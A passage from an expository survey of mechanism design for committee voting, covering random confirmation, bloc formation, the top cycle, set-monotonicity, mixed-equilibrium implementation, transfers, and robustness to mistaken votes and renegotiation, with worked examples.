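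She could therefore be indifferent only if the other ballots always gave the lead to the true majority option, and they cannot. Suppose p − 1 of the others prefer *a* and p + 1 prefer *b*. Most people then prefer *b*, so *b* would have to lead. If one of those p + 1 people preferred *a* instead, *a* would have p + 1 supporters, including voter 1, so *a* would have to lead. But everyone votes knowing only her own preference, so only one ballot would change, and with an even number of ballots that can at most turn a lead into a tie. Voter 1 therefore always thinks it possible that her vote will help, and strictly prefers to vote truthfully.

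Uncertainty thus restores sincere voting. In the previous example, voter 1 could safely vote for *b* only because she knew that the others would elect *a* without her.

It does little to strengthen the incentive, however. Suppose each of 101 voters is equally likely to prefer either option, and everyone else will vote for *b* whatever they prefer. Someone who switches to *a* gives it a chance of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. That is far higher than with a known bare majority, because more voters than that may prefer *a*, but it is still far too small to notice.

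Kirneva and Nuñez point out that majority rule fails *Bayesian monotonicity*, a condition that deterministic mechanisms need when voters have incomplete information. With two options, however, the lottery still only shortens the procedure, because voting in stages can avoid this condition without one. The condition applies to equilibria that place no restriction on behaviour after unexpected events. In a roll call where every combination of preferences is possible, any voter who votes before the result is settled might be decisive, so she votes truthfully and the majority option wins.

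### Abstention

Random confirmation can also remove the equilibrium in which the majority does not vote. Kirneva and Nuñez let people abstain in the vote and on the panel, where abstaining counts as refusing. The designer draws the panel from all n voters, including those who did not vote. If the vote is tied or nobody votes, a fair coin decides.

Suppose voters 4 and 5 vote for *b* while voters 1, 2 and 3 abstain. If voter 1 votes for *a* instead, *b* wins the vote by two to one. The panel again consists of voters 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/10, and hers is now one of only three ballots in the draw. Her vote gives *a* a chance of 1/30, so the original votes were not an equilibrium. (The formula in the paper divides by the whole electorate, which would treat abstentions as votes for *b*. The proof divides by the number of people who voted, as it should.)

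The general argument is the same. If *a* does not win the vote, some majority voter has abstained or voted for *b*, and she would gain by voting for *a* instead. Her vote may make *a* win, create a tie, or improve *a*'s odds in a random draw that might take place.

Turnout can still be very low. Kirneva and Nuñez note that there is an equilibrium in which only two people vote, both for the majority option. If voters 1 and 2 vote for *a* and the rest abstain, a vote for *b* by voter 4 leaves *a* ahead by two to one, and the panel approves *a*. The same two votes would be enough in an electorate of millions, provided voting costs nothing. With any cost, voter 1 would rather abstain, because *a* would still win by one vote to none.

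### Supermajorities and even numbers

Some reforms require more than a simple majority. Suppose *a* should win only if at least q of the n voters prefer it, where q is greater than p + 1, and the status quo *b* should win otherwise. Xiong's theorem implies that a higher threshold alone does not remove the bad equilibria.

A designer can adapt random confirmation to such a rule by making the panel's size depend on which option won the vote. If *a* won, the panel needs n − q + 1 members. When *a* deserves to win, at most n − q people oppose it, so a panel of this size includes a supporter. When *a* does not deserve to win, at least n − q + 1 people oppose it, so the panel might refuse it. By the same reasoning, the panel needs q members if *b* won.

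With a threshold of four out of five, a panel of two checks a win for *a*, and a panel of four checks a win for *b*. If voters 1 to 4 prefer *a* but everyone votes for *b*, voter 1 can give *a* a 4 per cent chance (1/5 × 1/5) by switching. Under unanimity, all five voters check a win for *b*. If they all prefer *a*, they are certain to refuse *b*, and the first voter to switch gives *a* a 20 per cent chance.

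The mechanism also works with an even number of voters, n = 2p, as long as one option has a strict majority. If preferences are tied, a panel of p + 1 always includes supporters of both options, so it approves whichever option won the vote. With two supporters on each side, everyone voting for *a* is an equilibrium, and so is everyone voting for *b*. Neither is an equilibrium under bloc formation. But if a tied vote leads to a coin toss, truthful voting is also an equilibrium and results in the toss.

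### The Verification mechanism

An early version of Kirneva and Nuñez's paper includes another multi-stage mechanism, *Verification*, in which everyone has the same role and there is no random panel. After a simultaneous vote, all voters say at the same time whether they ratify the result. If they all do, it stands. If anyone objects, everyone votes again, one after another in a known order. An option wins if at least p + 1 people vote for it both times.

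If no option does, there is normally a lottery whose odds depend on both votes. Suppose *a* received s votes in the first round and t in the second, while *b* received s′ and t′. The odds of *a* against *b* are then

(t/t′) · (s/s′)².

There are exceptions when a round is unanimous. If everyone votes for *b* in the first round, for example, *b* wins even if people change their minds in the second.

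Kirneva and Nuñez prove that the second round always ends as it would if everyone voted truthfully in it. Suppose all five voters plan to vote for *b* in the first round. If voter 1 votes for *a* instead and refuses to ratify the result, the second vote is three to two for *a*. Only voter 1 has voted for *a* twice, and only voters 4 and 5 have voted for *b* twice, so there is a lottery. The odds of *a* are (3/2) · (1/4)² = 3/32, so its probability is 3/35, or nearly 9 per cent.

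This is over four times the gain from random confirmation, and it shrinks much more slowly because an objection always leads to the second vote. With a bare majority, it is still 1.2 per cent among eleven voters and about one in 9,800 among 101.

The remark about sincere voters also applies to this mechanism. If voter 1 votes for *b* and the rest vote for *a*, voter 4 can object and vote for *b* in the second round. Only voters 2 and 3 then vote for *a* twice, so *b* gets a 4 per cent chance in the lottery. Voter 1 therefore votes for *a* in the first round to prevent this.

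The drawback is that the procedure can be slow. In some equilibria everyone ratifies the first vote, so two stages are enough. But after a truthful vote of three to two for *a*, voters 4 and 5 lose nothing by objecting. In Kirneva and Nuñez's example of an equilibrium they do object, and the committee has to hold a complete roll call even though nobody can change the result.

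## Majority rule with three or more options, and mixed equilibria

With two options, strict preferences and an odd number of voters, one option always has a majority. With three options, majority preferences may cycle, so that whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. The designer then has to decide what majority rule should prescribe. The best-known answers violate Maskin monotonicity, so she cannot implement them by holding lotteries only off the equilibrium path. She can still implement one of them, the top cycle, if she is willing to hold a lottery in equilibrium when majority preferences cycle.

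### Condorcet winners and cycles

An option is a *Condorcet winner* if, for every other option, more than half of the voters prefer it to that option. It need not be a popular first choice. Suppose three voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank *b*, *c*, *a*, and two rank *c*, *b*, *a*. Only two of the seven rank *b* first, but *b* beats *a* by four to three and *c* by five to two.

Three voters are enough to produce a profile without a Condorcet winner.

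| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 2 | *b*, *c*, *a* |
| 3 | *c*, *a*, *b* |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer *a* to *b*, voters 1 and 2 prefer *b* to *c*, and voters 2 and 3 prefer *c* to *a*. Each option therefore loses to another by two to one. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce such a cycle.

The top cycle is the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that option. In the example, it contains all three options.

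The *uncovered set* can be smaller. One option *covers* another if it beats that option and everything that option beats, and the uncovered set contains the options that nothing covers. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) gives an equivalent test: an option is uncovered exactly when it beats every other option directly or through one intermediate option. In the example, *a* loses to *c* but beats *b*, which beats *c*, so *a* is uncovered. The same test shows that *b* and *c* are uncovered too. With three options and an odd number of voters, the two sets always coincide.

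The top cycle and the uncovered set can differ with four options. Suppose the three voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*; *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*; and *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*. Then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d* and *d* beats *a*, so the top cycle contains all four options, even though everyone prefers *b* to *c*. Brandt's *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010) mentions this weakness of the top cycle. The uncovered set excludes *c*, because *b* beats *c* and also beats *d*, the only option that *c* beats. But *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) shows that when there are many options and no pairwise contest is too lopsided, the uncovered set for random majority results almost always includes every option.

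### Monotonicity with and without cycles

Suppose the designer knows there will be a Condorcet winner, as when an odd number of voters are choosing a level of spending and each likes a level less the further it is from her ideal. The rule that prescribes the Condorcet winner is then monotonic. If *c* beats every other option, and preferences change without any voter moving *c* below an option she had ranked it above, *c* still beats them all. With at least three voters the rule also satisfies no-veto power, because an option that all but one of them rank first is a Condorcet winner. Maskin's deterministic mechanism therefore implements the rule, so lotteries are unnecessary, as they are with two options.

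If cycles are possible, the rule must specify which options it permits when they occur. The top cycle rule permits all three options in the example, and *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (Mezzetti and Renou, 2010) uses the same cycle to show that this rule is not monotonic. Suppose voter 2 changes how she ranks *b* and *c*.

| Voter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
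| 2 | *b*, *c*, *a* | *c*, *b*, *a* |
| 3 | *c*, *a*, *b* | *c*, *a*, *b* |
| Top cycle | *a*, *b* and *c* | *c* |

Option *c* is now the Condorcet winner, so the rule no longer prescribes *a*. But *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking (voter 2 ranked it last before and still does), so monotonicity would require the rule to keep prescribing it. The uncovered set violates monotonicity in the same way.

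The designer's difficulty is that only voter 2's preferences have changed, and she cannot object. If an equilibrium led to *a* for certain before the change, voter 2 was getting her worst option and had no message that could alter the outcome, and she still has none after the change. The theorem of Bochet and of Benoît and Ok therefore does not cover the top cycle.

### Counting mixed equilibria as equilibria

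Most work on Nash implementation ignores equilibria in which voters randomise. Mezzetti and Renou see no good reason for this. The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium can describe voters' uncertainty about what the others will do, so nobody has to toss a coin. Almost all mixed equilibria also resemble equilibria of a slightly different game, in which each voter picks a definite message but the others are not quite sure of her preferences. In some laboratory games, such as chicken, mixed equilibria predict behaviour well.

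These equilibria can be a danger to the designer, as in the modulo game, where the minority's option won 40 per cent of the time. Mezzetti and Renou found that they can also help her. In their definition, a mechanism implements a rule in mixed Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold at every preference profile, whatever utilities lie behind the voters' rankings:

- each prescribed option has a positive chance of winning in some equilibrium, pure or mixed, and
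- no other option has any chance of winning in any equilibrium.

Maskin's definition also includes the second condition, but it requires a pure equilibrium for each prescribed option that leads to that option for certain.

Mezzetti and Renou illustrate the difference with two voters, four options and two possible profiles.

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | *b*, *a*, *c*, *d* | *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* | *a* |
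| R′ | *a*, *d*, *c*, *b* | *c*, *d*, *a*, *b* | all four |

Both voters rank *b* last at R′ and higher at R. If some equilibrium led to *b* for certain at R′, it would remain an equilibrium at R, where the rule does not prescribe *b*. So no mechanism implements this rule in Maskin's sense. But the following mechanism, which gives each voter two messages, implements it in mixed equilibrium.

| | 2 sends "left" | 2 sends "right" |
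|---|---|---|
| 1 sends "up" | *a* | *b* |
| 1 sends "down" | *d* | *c* |

At R, voter 1 is better off with "up" whatever voter 2 does, and voter 2 then prefers "left", so *a* wins. At R′ there are two pure equilibria, which lead to *a* and *c*, and a mixed one. If each voter values her options at 3, 2, 1 and 0, both randomise evenly in the mixed equilibrium and each option wins a quarter of the time. Option *b* can now win because the voters may fail to coordinate. The rule is contrived, since nobody would want to permit an option that both voters rank last, but it shows why monotonicity is no longer necessary. As *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019) explains, Maskin's condition concerns a single outcome, while a mixed equilibrium may have several.

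### Set-monotonicity

The condition that replaces monotonicity is *set-monotonicity*. For strict preferences, it requires that

if Lᵢ(x, R) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, R′) for every voter i and every option x in F(R), then F(R) ⊆ F(R′).

Maskin monotonicity protects each prescribed option separately, whereas set-monotonicity protects them only if none of them has fallen in anyone's ranking.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that none of the options in F(R) has fallen. Then there are utilities for the new rankings that leave the value of every option in F(R) unchanged and raise the value of no other option. Any equilibrium at R leads only to options in F(R), so each voter's payoff is the same as before and no deviation has become more attractive. It is therefore still an equilibrium, and the rule must still prescribe every option that might win in it.

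The top cycle satisfies this condition. In a cycle of three options, it contains all three, so if none has fallen relative to another, nobody's ranking has changed. With more options, every member still beats every option outside the top cycle, and the results among members are the same, so the top cycle does not change. It also satisfies no-veto power. Mezzetti and Renou prove that with strict preferences and at least three voters, these two properties are enough for implementation in mixed Nash equilibrium.

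In the paper's mechanism, if all the voters report the same profile, the designer draws one of the options that the rule prescribes for that profile, each with equal probability. If a single voter reports a different profile, that voter may ask the designer to replace any of these options, with some fixed probability, with one that the voter likes less according to the others' report.

Suppose everyone reports the original cycle, although voter 2 now prefers *c* to *b*. Each option then has a one-third chance of winning. Voter 2 cannot object to *a*, but she can ask for *c* in place of *b*, because everyone reported that she prefers *b* to *c*. If the designer grants such requests half the time, the chances of *a*, *b* and *c* become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. This is better for voter 2 whatever her attitude to risk, so the false report is not an equilibrium. If the report had been true, the same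 request would have made her worse off. Her objection to *b* thus rules out an equilibrium in which *a* could also have won.

Only the designer randomises in the truthful equilibrium. Mezzetti and Renou note that set-monotonicity is still necessary if equilibria must be pure but may lead to lotteries. Xiong later proved that requiring a pure equilibrium to exist makes no difference on its own. The important change from Bochet's mechanism is therefore that the designer sometimes holds the lottery in equilibrium. Unlike the random-ballot rule, the mechanism never gives an unprescribed option a chance of winning in equilibrium. It elects a Condorcet winner for certain and holds the lottery only when there is none.

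The mechanism still relies on an integer game when two or more voters dissent. Mezzetti and Renou also construct finite mechanisms, but these do not suit a committee. They require the designer to be able to give one voter the equivalent of any option while leaving everyone else as badly off as in the worst outcome. This is possible when the designer is dividing money or goods, but not when one decision applies to everybody. The rule must also always permit one particular voter's favourite among the options it ever prescribes. The top cycle fails this condition, since any voter's favourite may lose to every other option.

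### Rules that remain out of reach

Set-monotonicity still excludes plurality and Borda. In the seven-voter example, plurality elects *a*, which has three first places to two each for *b* and *c*. If the two voters who rank *c* first move *b* to the top, *b* wins by four to three, although nobody has changed their opinion of *a*. The Condorcet winner is *b* in both cases, so the plurality result changes only because the voters who oppose *a* were split at first.

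The uncovered set also fails once there are five options. Suppose the majority results are as follows.

| Option | Beats |
|---|---|
| *a* | *c*, *e* |
| *b* | *a*, *c* |
| *c* | *d*, *e* |
| *d* | *a*, *b*, *e* |
| *e* | *b* |

Option *d* covers *e*, and the other four options are uncovered. But *a* is uncovered only because it beats *e*, which beats *b*. If one voter moves *b* above *e* and this reverses the result between them, *b* beats *a* and everything that *a* beats. The rule then drops *a*, although none of the four options it had selected has fallen in anyone's ranking. So no mechanism can implement the uncovered set in mixed equilibrium for every number of options. The top cycle can be implemented, even though it sometimes includes an option that everyone likes less than another.

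### Whether strength of preference helps

Mezzetti and Renou's mechanism must work for all utilities that fit the voters' rankings. Xiong's characterisation of Nash implementation by stochastic mechanisms shows that even a designer who knows more about the utilities cannot avoid the draw by always choosing, say, *a* in the three-voter cycle.

Xiong lets the designer use what she knows about the utilities that go with each possible profile. Bochet, and Benoît and Ok, need restrictions on ties that Xiong does not, but they assume less about how people compare lotteries. Xiong's condition is monotonicity applied to lotteries. If preferences change but every voter still likes the prescribed option at least as much as each lottery she liked no better before, the rule must prescribe the same option.

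The condition's exception for ties applies when a voter ranks the prescribed option joint last with others, and at some other possible profile she is still indifferent among those same options while everyone else ranks them all joint first. In that case, no message of hers can change the outcome. If one did, both outcomes would be equilibrium outcomes at the other profile, where the rule allows only one.

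The three-voter cycle has no ties. If the rule prescribes *a*, voter 2 gets her worst option, so the only lottery she likes no better than *a* is *a* itself. This is still true if she moves *c* above *b*, however strong her preferences are, so the rule would have to keep prescribing *a* even though *c* is now the Condorcet winner. The same problem arises with voter 3 if the rule prescribes *b*, and with voter 1 if it prescribes *c*, because each ranks that option last. So if all strict rankings are possible, no rule that elects every Condorcet winner and always prescribes exactly one option is implementable with three voters, even with lotteries off the equilibrium path.

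A third option can nevertheless let a designer implement more rules under other assumptions about behaviour. *Börgers's Open Question Resolved* considers voters who discard dominated messages round by round. With two options, a designer can then implement only dictatorial rules, but with three or more, finite mechanisms with lotteries can implement some non-dictatorial rules.

### A finite mechanism with transfers

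If the designer can also pay and fine the voters, she can replace the integer game with a finite mechanism that has no bad mixed equilibria. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) prove in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* that Maskin monotonicity is then necessary and sufficient for implementing rules that prescribe a single option. Their definition of implementation still requires a pure equilibrium, as Maskin's does, and no money changes hands in any equilibrium.

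Each voter reports her own preferences and, separately, a complete preference profile, so she reports her own preferences twice. When every profile is possible, the mechanism works as follows.

1. The designer draws two voters, i and j, in random order.
2. If their profiles agree and j's report of her own preferences gives her no reason to object, the designer chooses the option prescribed at that profile.
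3. Otherwise, she usually carries out j's objection to i's profile or, if j has none, the option prescribed there. With a small probability she instead holds a lottery that depends on i's or j's report of her own preferences, and is best for that voter if the report is honest.

The transfers keep the profiles consistent with one another and with the voters' reports about themselves. Voter i pays a fine for each other voter j whose profile describes i differently from i's own profile. If their profiles describe j differently, i receives a payment if her description matches j's separate report about herself, and pays a fine if it does not. These amounts are larger than anything a voter could gain by changing the decision.

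Suppose that in some equilibrium a voter might object to the profile that the others report. The small lottery might then take place, which gives the voters a strict incentive to report their own preferences honestly. The transfers reward everyone for describing the other voters as those voters describe themselves, so all the profiles are true. But nobody has a valid objection to a true profile, because an objection must lead to something that the voter likes no better according to that profile. So there are no objections in equilibrium. The voters agree on a profile, and by monotonicity the option it prescribes is the right one, even if the profile is slightly false.

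With five voters and two options, each voter has 64 possible messages. Chen and colleagues have a simpler version for cases with at least three voters where every profile is possible. Each voter reports only one profile, which reduces the number of messages to 32. With five voters and three options, the simpler version reduces the number from 46,656 to 7,776.

Money also gives voters new ways to object. Suppose the designer again wants to choose *a* in the three-voter cycle, and voter 2 values *b* at $200, *c* at $100 and *a* at nothing. The designer can offer her *c* for $150. She would lose $50 by accepting, so she does not object. If she later values *c* at $200 and *b* at $100, she gains $50 by objecting, and *a* no longer wins. This works only because *c* has become more valuable to her. If *b* had instead fallen to $50 while *c* was still worth $100, no price for *c* would make her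 object only after the change.

Large fines are hard to imagine in a parliament or a referendum. Chen and colleagues show that with at least three voters the transfers can be as small as the designer likes, provided the rule is already monotonic when objections can involve only lotteries between options. The result covers majority rule with two options and choosing the Condorcet winner when one is sure to exist, but not a rule that always chooses *a* in the cycle.

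A general theorem about finite mechanisms must restrict the environment in some way. In Jackson's two-voter example, a monotonic rule prescribes an option that both voters rank joint last at one profile. Any finite mechanism that implements the rule in pure equilibria then has a mixed equilibrium in which the voters sometimes get something better. Majority rule does not have this defect, and with two options the bloc formation mechanism needs no money.

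Chen and colleagues' mechanism also still works if voters are slightly unsure of one another's preferences. Chen and colleagues cite results by Chung and Ely and by Aghion and others that implementation in undominated or subgame perfect equilibria still works under such doubts only if the rule is Maskin monotonic. Vartiainen's method can implement the top cycle by voting in stages, but these results suggest that it may depend on voters knowing one another's preferences exactly.

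### Comparing lotteries over three options

With three options, the designer can no longer infer from a voter's ranking which lotteries she prefers. Suppose the designer asks for rankings and draws evenly from the top cycle. In the three-voter cycle, voter 1 could falsely report *b*, *a*, *c*, which makes *b* the apparent Condorcet winner. She then gets her second choice for certain instead of an even draw among all three. If she values *a*, *b* and *c* at 100, 80 and 0, the false report raises her expected utility from 60 to 80. If she instead values *b* at only 1, it lowers her expected utility from about 34 to 1.

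Brandt proves that the top cycle is immune to manipulation in a weaker sense. No voter can obtain a new set in which every option is at least as good for her as every option in the old one, with a strict improvement somewhere. Voter 1's lie does not count as manipulation in this sense, because *b* is worse than *a*. This test is reasonable if voters know nothing about how the designer will choose from the set, but if the designer has announced an even draw, they do know.

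Stochastic dominance does not settle such choices, and the designer cannot treat them as ties. Heo and Manjunath (2017), in *Implementation in stochastic dominance Nash equilibria*, give the example of a voter who ranks *a*, *b*, *c* and compares *b* for certain with two lotteries between *a* and *c*, the first with a 40 per cent chance of *a* and the second with 60 per cent. Her ranking does not determine whether she prefers *b* to either lottery. If both comparisons counted as ties, she would have to be indifferent between the two lotteries, but she prefers the second because it gives her a higher chance of *a*.

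There are therefore two ways to define an equilibrium from rankings alone. In a *strong* equilibrium, the outcome stochastically dominates every different outcome a voter could reach by deviating. In a *weak* equilibrium, no outcome she could reach dominates the current one. Every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for all utilities that fit the rankings, and every Nash equilibrium for at least some such utilities is a weak equilibrium. Kirneva and Nuñez point out that all three notions coincide with two options, because stochastic dominance then ranks every pair of lotteries.

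Heo and Manjunath show how they differ in the three-voter cycle under plurality rule, with ties broken by an even draw. Voter 1 values *a*, *b* and *c* at 100, 1 and 0, and voter 3 values *c*, *a* and *b* at 100, 99 and 0.

| Votes of 1, 2 and 3 | Winner | Possible deviation | Strong | Nash | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *a*, *a* | *a* | none that matters | yes | yes | yes |
| *a*, *b*, *a* | *a* | 3 votes for *c*, causing a draw | no | yes | yes |
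| *b*, *b*, *c* | *b* | 1 votes for *a*, causing a draw | no | no | yes |

Voter 3 would rather keep *a*, worth 99 to her, than accept a draw worth about 66. Voter 1 would rather have a draw worth about 34 than keep *b*, worth 1. Neither preference follows from the rankings alone.

Heo and Manjunath study rules that prescribe lotteries as well as single options, and find a necessary and sufficient condition for each kind of equilibrium. Suppose the rule prescribes a lottery at R. For strong equilibria, the rule must also prescribe it at R′ if, for every voter, it still dominates every lottery it dominated at R. For weak equilibria, the rule must also prescribe it at R′ if no new lottery dominates it for any voter.

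This makes it possible to implement a version of majority rule that specifies each option's probability in a cycle. One candidate is the *maximal lottery*, which *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) describes as an optimal strategy in a two-player game based on the majority margins. Each player names an option, and the player whose option beats the other's by majority vote wins the margin of that vote. A Condorcet winner is the best choice in this game. In the three-voter cycle, the game is rock, paper, scissors, so the maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance.

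With three options, strict preferences and an odd number of voters (at least three), this rule satisfies both conditions. When majority preferences cycle, every option has some chance of winning, so a voter whose ranking changes would now welcome some small shift of probability that she would have rejected before. Neither condition then requires the rule to keep the old lottery. When there is a Condorcet winner, both conditions reduce to ordinary monotonicity.

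The designer still has to choose between the two guarantees. A mechanism that implements the rule in strong equilibria may have other equilibria, like *a*, *b*, *a* in the table, from which voters with particular utilities would not deviate. If she uses weak equilibria, she rules out every wrong outcome that could be an equilibrium for some utilities, but the right outcome may not be an equilibrium for the voters' actual utilities. Mezzetti and Renou's mechanism avoids this choice because it works for all utilities that fit the rankings, but it guarantees only which options can win, not their odds in every equilibrium.

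## Whether the lottery would be held, and whether voters would respond

The proofs assume that the designer would hold the lottery, that voters send the messages they mean to send, and that they act on any gain, however small. A committee that has never seen the lottery held may doubt all three assumptions.

### What a group would do instead of the draw

Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer *a*, but all five voters have formed a bloc for *b*. Voter 1 then breaks up the bloc by voting for *a*. The rules of bloc formation now call for a lottery. But the voters know that three of them prefer *a*, and they may ask why they should hold one.

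If the majority knows it prefers *a* and adopts it instead of holding the draw, the mechanism works better than before. By breaking up the bloc, voter 1 then gets *a* for certain instead of with a 40 per cent chance. This creates no new way for *b* to win, since *b* needs a bloc and some majority voter can always break one up.

The designer, however, sees the ballots but not the voters' preferences. After voter 1's switch she has four votes for *b* and one for *a*, and the natural response is to call off the draw and announce *b*. If voters expect her to do that, voter 1 gains nothing by switching, and the bad equilibrium returns. A new majority vote could also fail, because everyone voting for *b* is an equilibrium of that vote too. What the group would do instead of the draw therefore matters more than whether it would hold the draw. If the group could be trusted to pick the majority's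 option after a breakdown, it could have done so at the start and would have had little need of the mechanism.

Eric Maskin and John Moore's standard theory of renegotiation considers a more limited kind of interference, in which people replace an outcome when they can all agree on one that is better for them. The designer must therefore judge every outcome by what people would turn it into. This does not threaten the lottery when there are two options and the group is divided, because any change in the odds that pleases voter 1 displeases voter 4. If all five prefer *a*, they would agree to replace the draw with *a*, which only gives them a stronger reason to break up a false bloc. Voters who care a great deal could pay the others to give up their chance in the draw, but they could also pay them to give up a majority decision, so the problem is not specific to lotteries.

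Random confirmation needs a firmer commitment. Suppose again that everyone but voter 1 votes for *b*, and that the panel consists of voters 1, 2 and 3, who all refuse to confirm it. Three of the five have now rejected *b* on the record, so adopting *a* seems sensible, but the designer must still hold a draw that *b* wins with probability 80 per cent. If voters expect the designer to adopt *a* instead, their ballots no longer matter once the panel has refused, and everyone voting for *b* becomes an equilibrium again. Option *b* then wins 90 per cent of the time, because *a* wins only if the panel is voters 1, 2 and 3, and voter 1 can't improve on that by changing her vote. Here the group must hold the draw even after it has learned what the majority wants, because only the draw gives people a reason to vote truthfully.

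With three or more options, even unanimous renegotiation can defeat a lottery. Consider the rule that designers can implement only with lotteries, and the profile U at which voter 1 ranks *b*, *c*, *a* and the other two rank *c*, *b*, *a*. The lottery gave *c* a 10 per cent chance and *a* the rest, so that voters 2 and 3 would not be content with it. But all three voters prefer *c* to *a*, and they could agree to take *c* for certain. Voters 2 and 3 would then have their favourite, and the equilibrium that the lottery was supposed to remove would be back. (The rule is a poor candidate anyway if people can renegotiate, since at another profile it permits *a* when everyone prefers *b*.)

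A designer can make the lottery harder to cancel by writing it into the rules and having an outsider or a computer run it. But she cannot build a record of holding it, because it is never held if the mechanism works as intended. The committee therefore never learns whether its members would accept an unwelcome result, as it soon would under the random-ballot rule.

### One mistaken vote

A voter may also tick the wrong box. Suppose voters 1 to 4 prefer *a*, voter 5 prefers *b*, all vote truthfully, and they nominate one another as follows.

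| Voter | Prefers | Nominates | Nominations received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 | *a* | 3 and 4 | 2 |
| 3 | *a* | 4 and 1 | 2 |
| 4 | *a* | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 5 | *b* | 4 and 1 | 0 |

Voters 1 to 4 form a bloc, *a* wins, and the messages are an equilibrium. Suppose voter 4 then votes for *b* by mistake. Voters 2 and 3 have nominated her, so they no longer belong to any bloc, and the designer holds the lottery. Voter 4 has three of the ten nominations and voter 5 has none, so *b* wins with probability 30 per cent.

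In this example, four of the five committee members like *a*, one of them makes a mistake, and only the mechanism with nominations puts the result at risk. An ordinary majority vote would still elect *a* by three to two. Random confirmation would also elect *a*, because every panel of three includes at least two people who like *a*.

The comparison changes when *a* has only a bare majority. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer *a* and nominate one another, while voters 4 and 5 vote for *b* and nominate each other and voter 1. If voter 2 votes for *b* by mistake, *b* wins an ordinary vote outright, but under bloc formation the mistake leads only to a lottery. The table gives *b*'s chance of winning after one mistaken vote, assuming everyone on a panel answers truthfully.

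| Prefer *a* | Mistaken voter | Majority vote | Random confirmation | Bloc formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 or 4 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2 or 3 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 100% | 96% | 60% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 or 3 | 100% | 96% | 40% |

Bloc formation thus tolerates mistakes better than an ordinary vote in the closest contests and worse in all others. The difference is large in a big electorate. Suppose each of 101 people votes for the wrong option with probability 1 per cent, and the minority voters nominate one another as far as they can. If 51 people prefer *a*, then *b* wins about 27 per cent of the time in an ordinary vote and about 20 per cent under bloc formation. If 60 people prefer *a*, then *b* practically never wins an ordinary vote, but it still wins about 14 per cent of the time under bloc formation, because the effective bloc has at least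 51 members and a mistake by any one of them triggers the lottery.

Nominations also give voters more chances to make mistakes. With a bare majority of 51, the bloc needs 2,550 names to be correct. If each name has one chance in a thousand of being an opponent's, all of them are correct only about 8 per cent of the time. The lottery, which is meant never to be held, would then be the usual result, and *b* would win nearly half of the draws.

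### Why some fragility is unavoidable

No mechanism with a single simultaneous vote can remove the bad equilibria while giving fewer people the power to upset a good one. The counting argument from Xiong's theorem applies to any such mechanism that fully implements majority rule in Nash equilibrium. Suppose all five voters prefer *a* and it wins in equilibrium. Every group of three must then contain somebody who can give *b* a chance. Otherwise *a* would still win in equilibrium if those three came to prefer *b*. In general, at least p + 1 voters must have this power. The smallest bloc has exactly p + 1 members, so bloc formation gives no more people than necessary the power to do harm by accident.

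By the same argument, a lottery reduces the harm from a voter's mistake and the incentive to break up a false bloc by the same amount. In Maskin's original mechanism, a voter who asks for *b* by mistake when everyone prefers *a* gets *b* for certain. With the lottery, *b* gets only a 30 per cent chance when voter 4 slips. But if she and most of the others had really preferred *b*, that 30 per cent would have been her reward for breaking up a false bloc for *a*. The messages are identical in both cases, so the mechanism must produce the same lottery.

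This argument does not apply to random confirmation, because it has a second stage in which the panel's answers depend on what its members want. The same ballots can therefore lead to different results at different preference profiles. Mistakes on the panel can still matter. Suppose voters 2, 3 and 5 are called in that order after a four-to-one vote for *a*. Voter 2 may refuse because she expects voter 3 to approve. If voter 3 then refuses by mistake, voter 5 will refuse too, and *b* has a 20 per cent chance in the draw. Panel members who like the winner can prevent this by approving it at once, which leaves them no worse off.

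### Safe implementation

Gavan and Penta introduced *safe implementation*, a formal standard for mechanisms that have to withstand mistakes. *Safe Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (Chopra, Gavan and Penta, 2025) extends it to voters who randomise. For each preference profile, the designer specifies the options the social choice rule prescribes and a possibly larger set of *acceptable* options. The mechanism must fully implement the rule, and if up to k voters depart from an equilibrium in any way, every option that might then win must be acceptable.

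Chopra and colleagues mention other motives for this requirement besides mistakes. Some designers have limited commitment and would not carry out certain outcomes, and others cannot use them because institutions or ethics forbid it. The requirement therefore covers both worries about lotteries discussed so far.

With two options, if *a* has the majority, either *b* is acceptable too, which makes the safety requirement empty, or only *a* is. Gavan and Penta proved that if only the prescribed option is ever acceptable, the social choice rule must be constant. Majority rule is not constant, so no mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium with perfect safety, even against one mistaken voter. The argument in the last section shows that the designer cannot get safety at selected profiles either. Even if she requires it only when all five voters prefer *a*, the equilibrium at that profile would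 have to remain an equilibrium however preferences changed.

This result may overstate the case against lotteries, because the definition depends only on which options might win. A one per cent chance of *b* counts as a failure, just as *b* for certain does. A small lottery is much safer than Maskin's deterministic objection for someone who cares how likely the wrong result is, and not only whether it is possible, though it is also a weaker incentive, as before.

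The designer can do more when there are more options. The necessary condition that Chopra and colleagues identify, *set-comonotonicity*, jointly restricts the prescribed and acceptable options. Together with a version of no-veto power and mild restrictions on preferences, it is sufficient for safety against mistakes by any number of voters below half the electorate. The top cycle, which Mezzetti and Renou showed to be implementable in mixed equilibrium, fails this condition, and no mechanism implements it safely unless the designer accepts every option. So she can safely use a lottery over the members of a majority cycle only if she would accept any option after a mistake.

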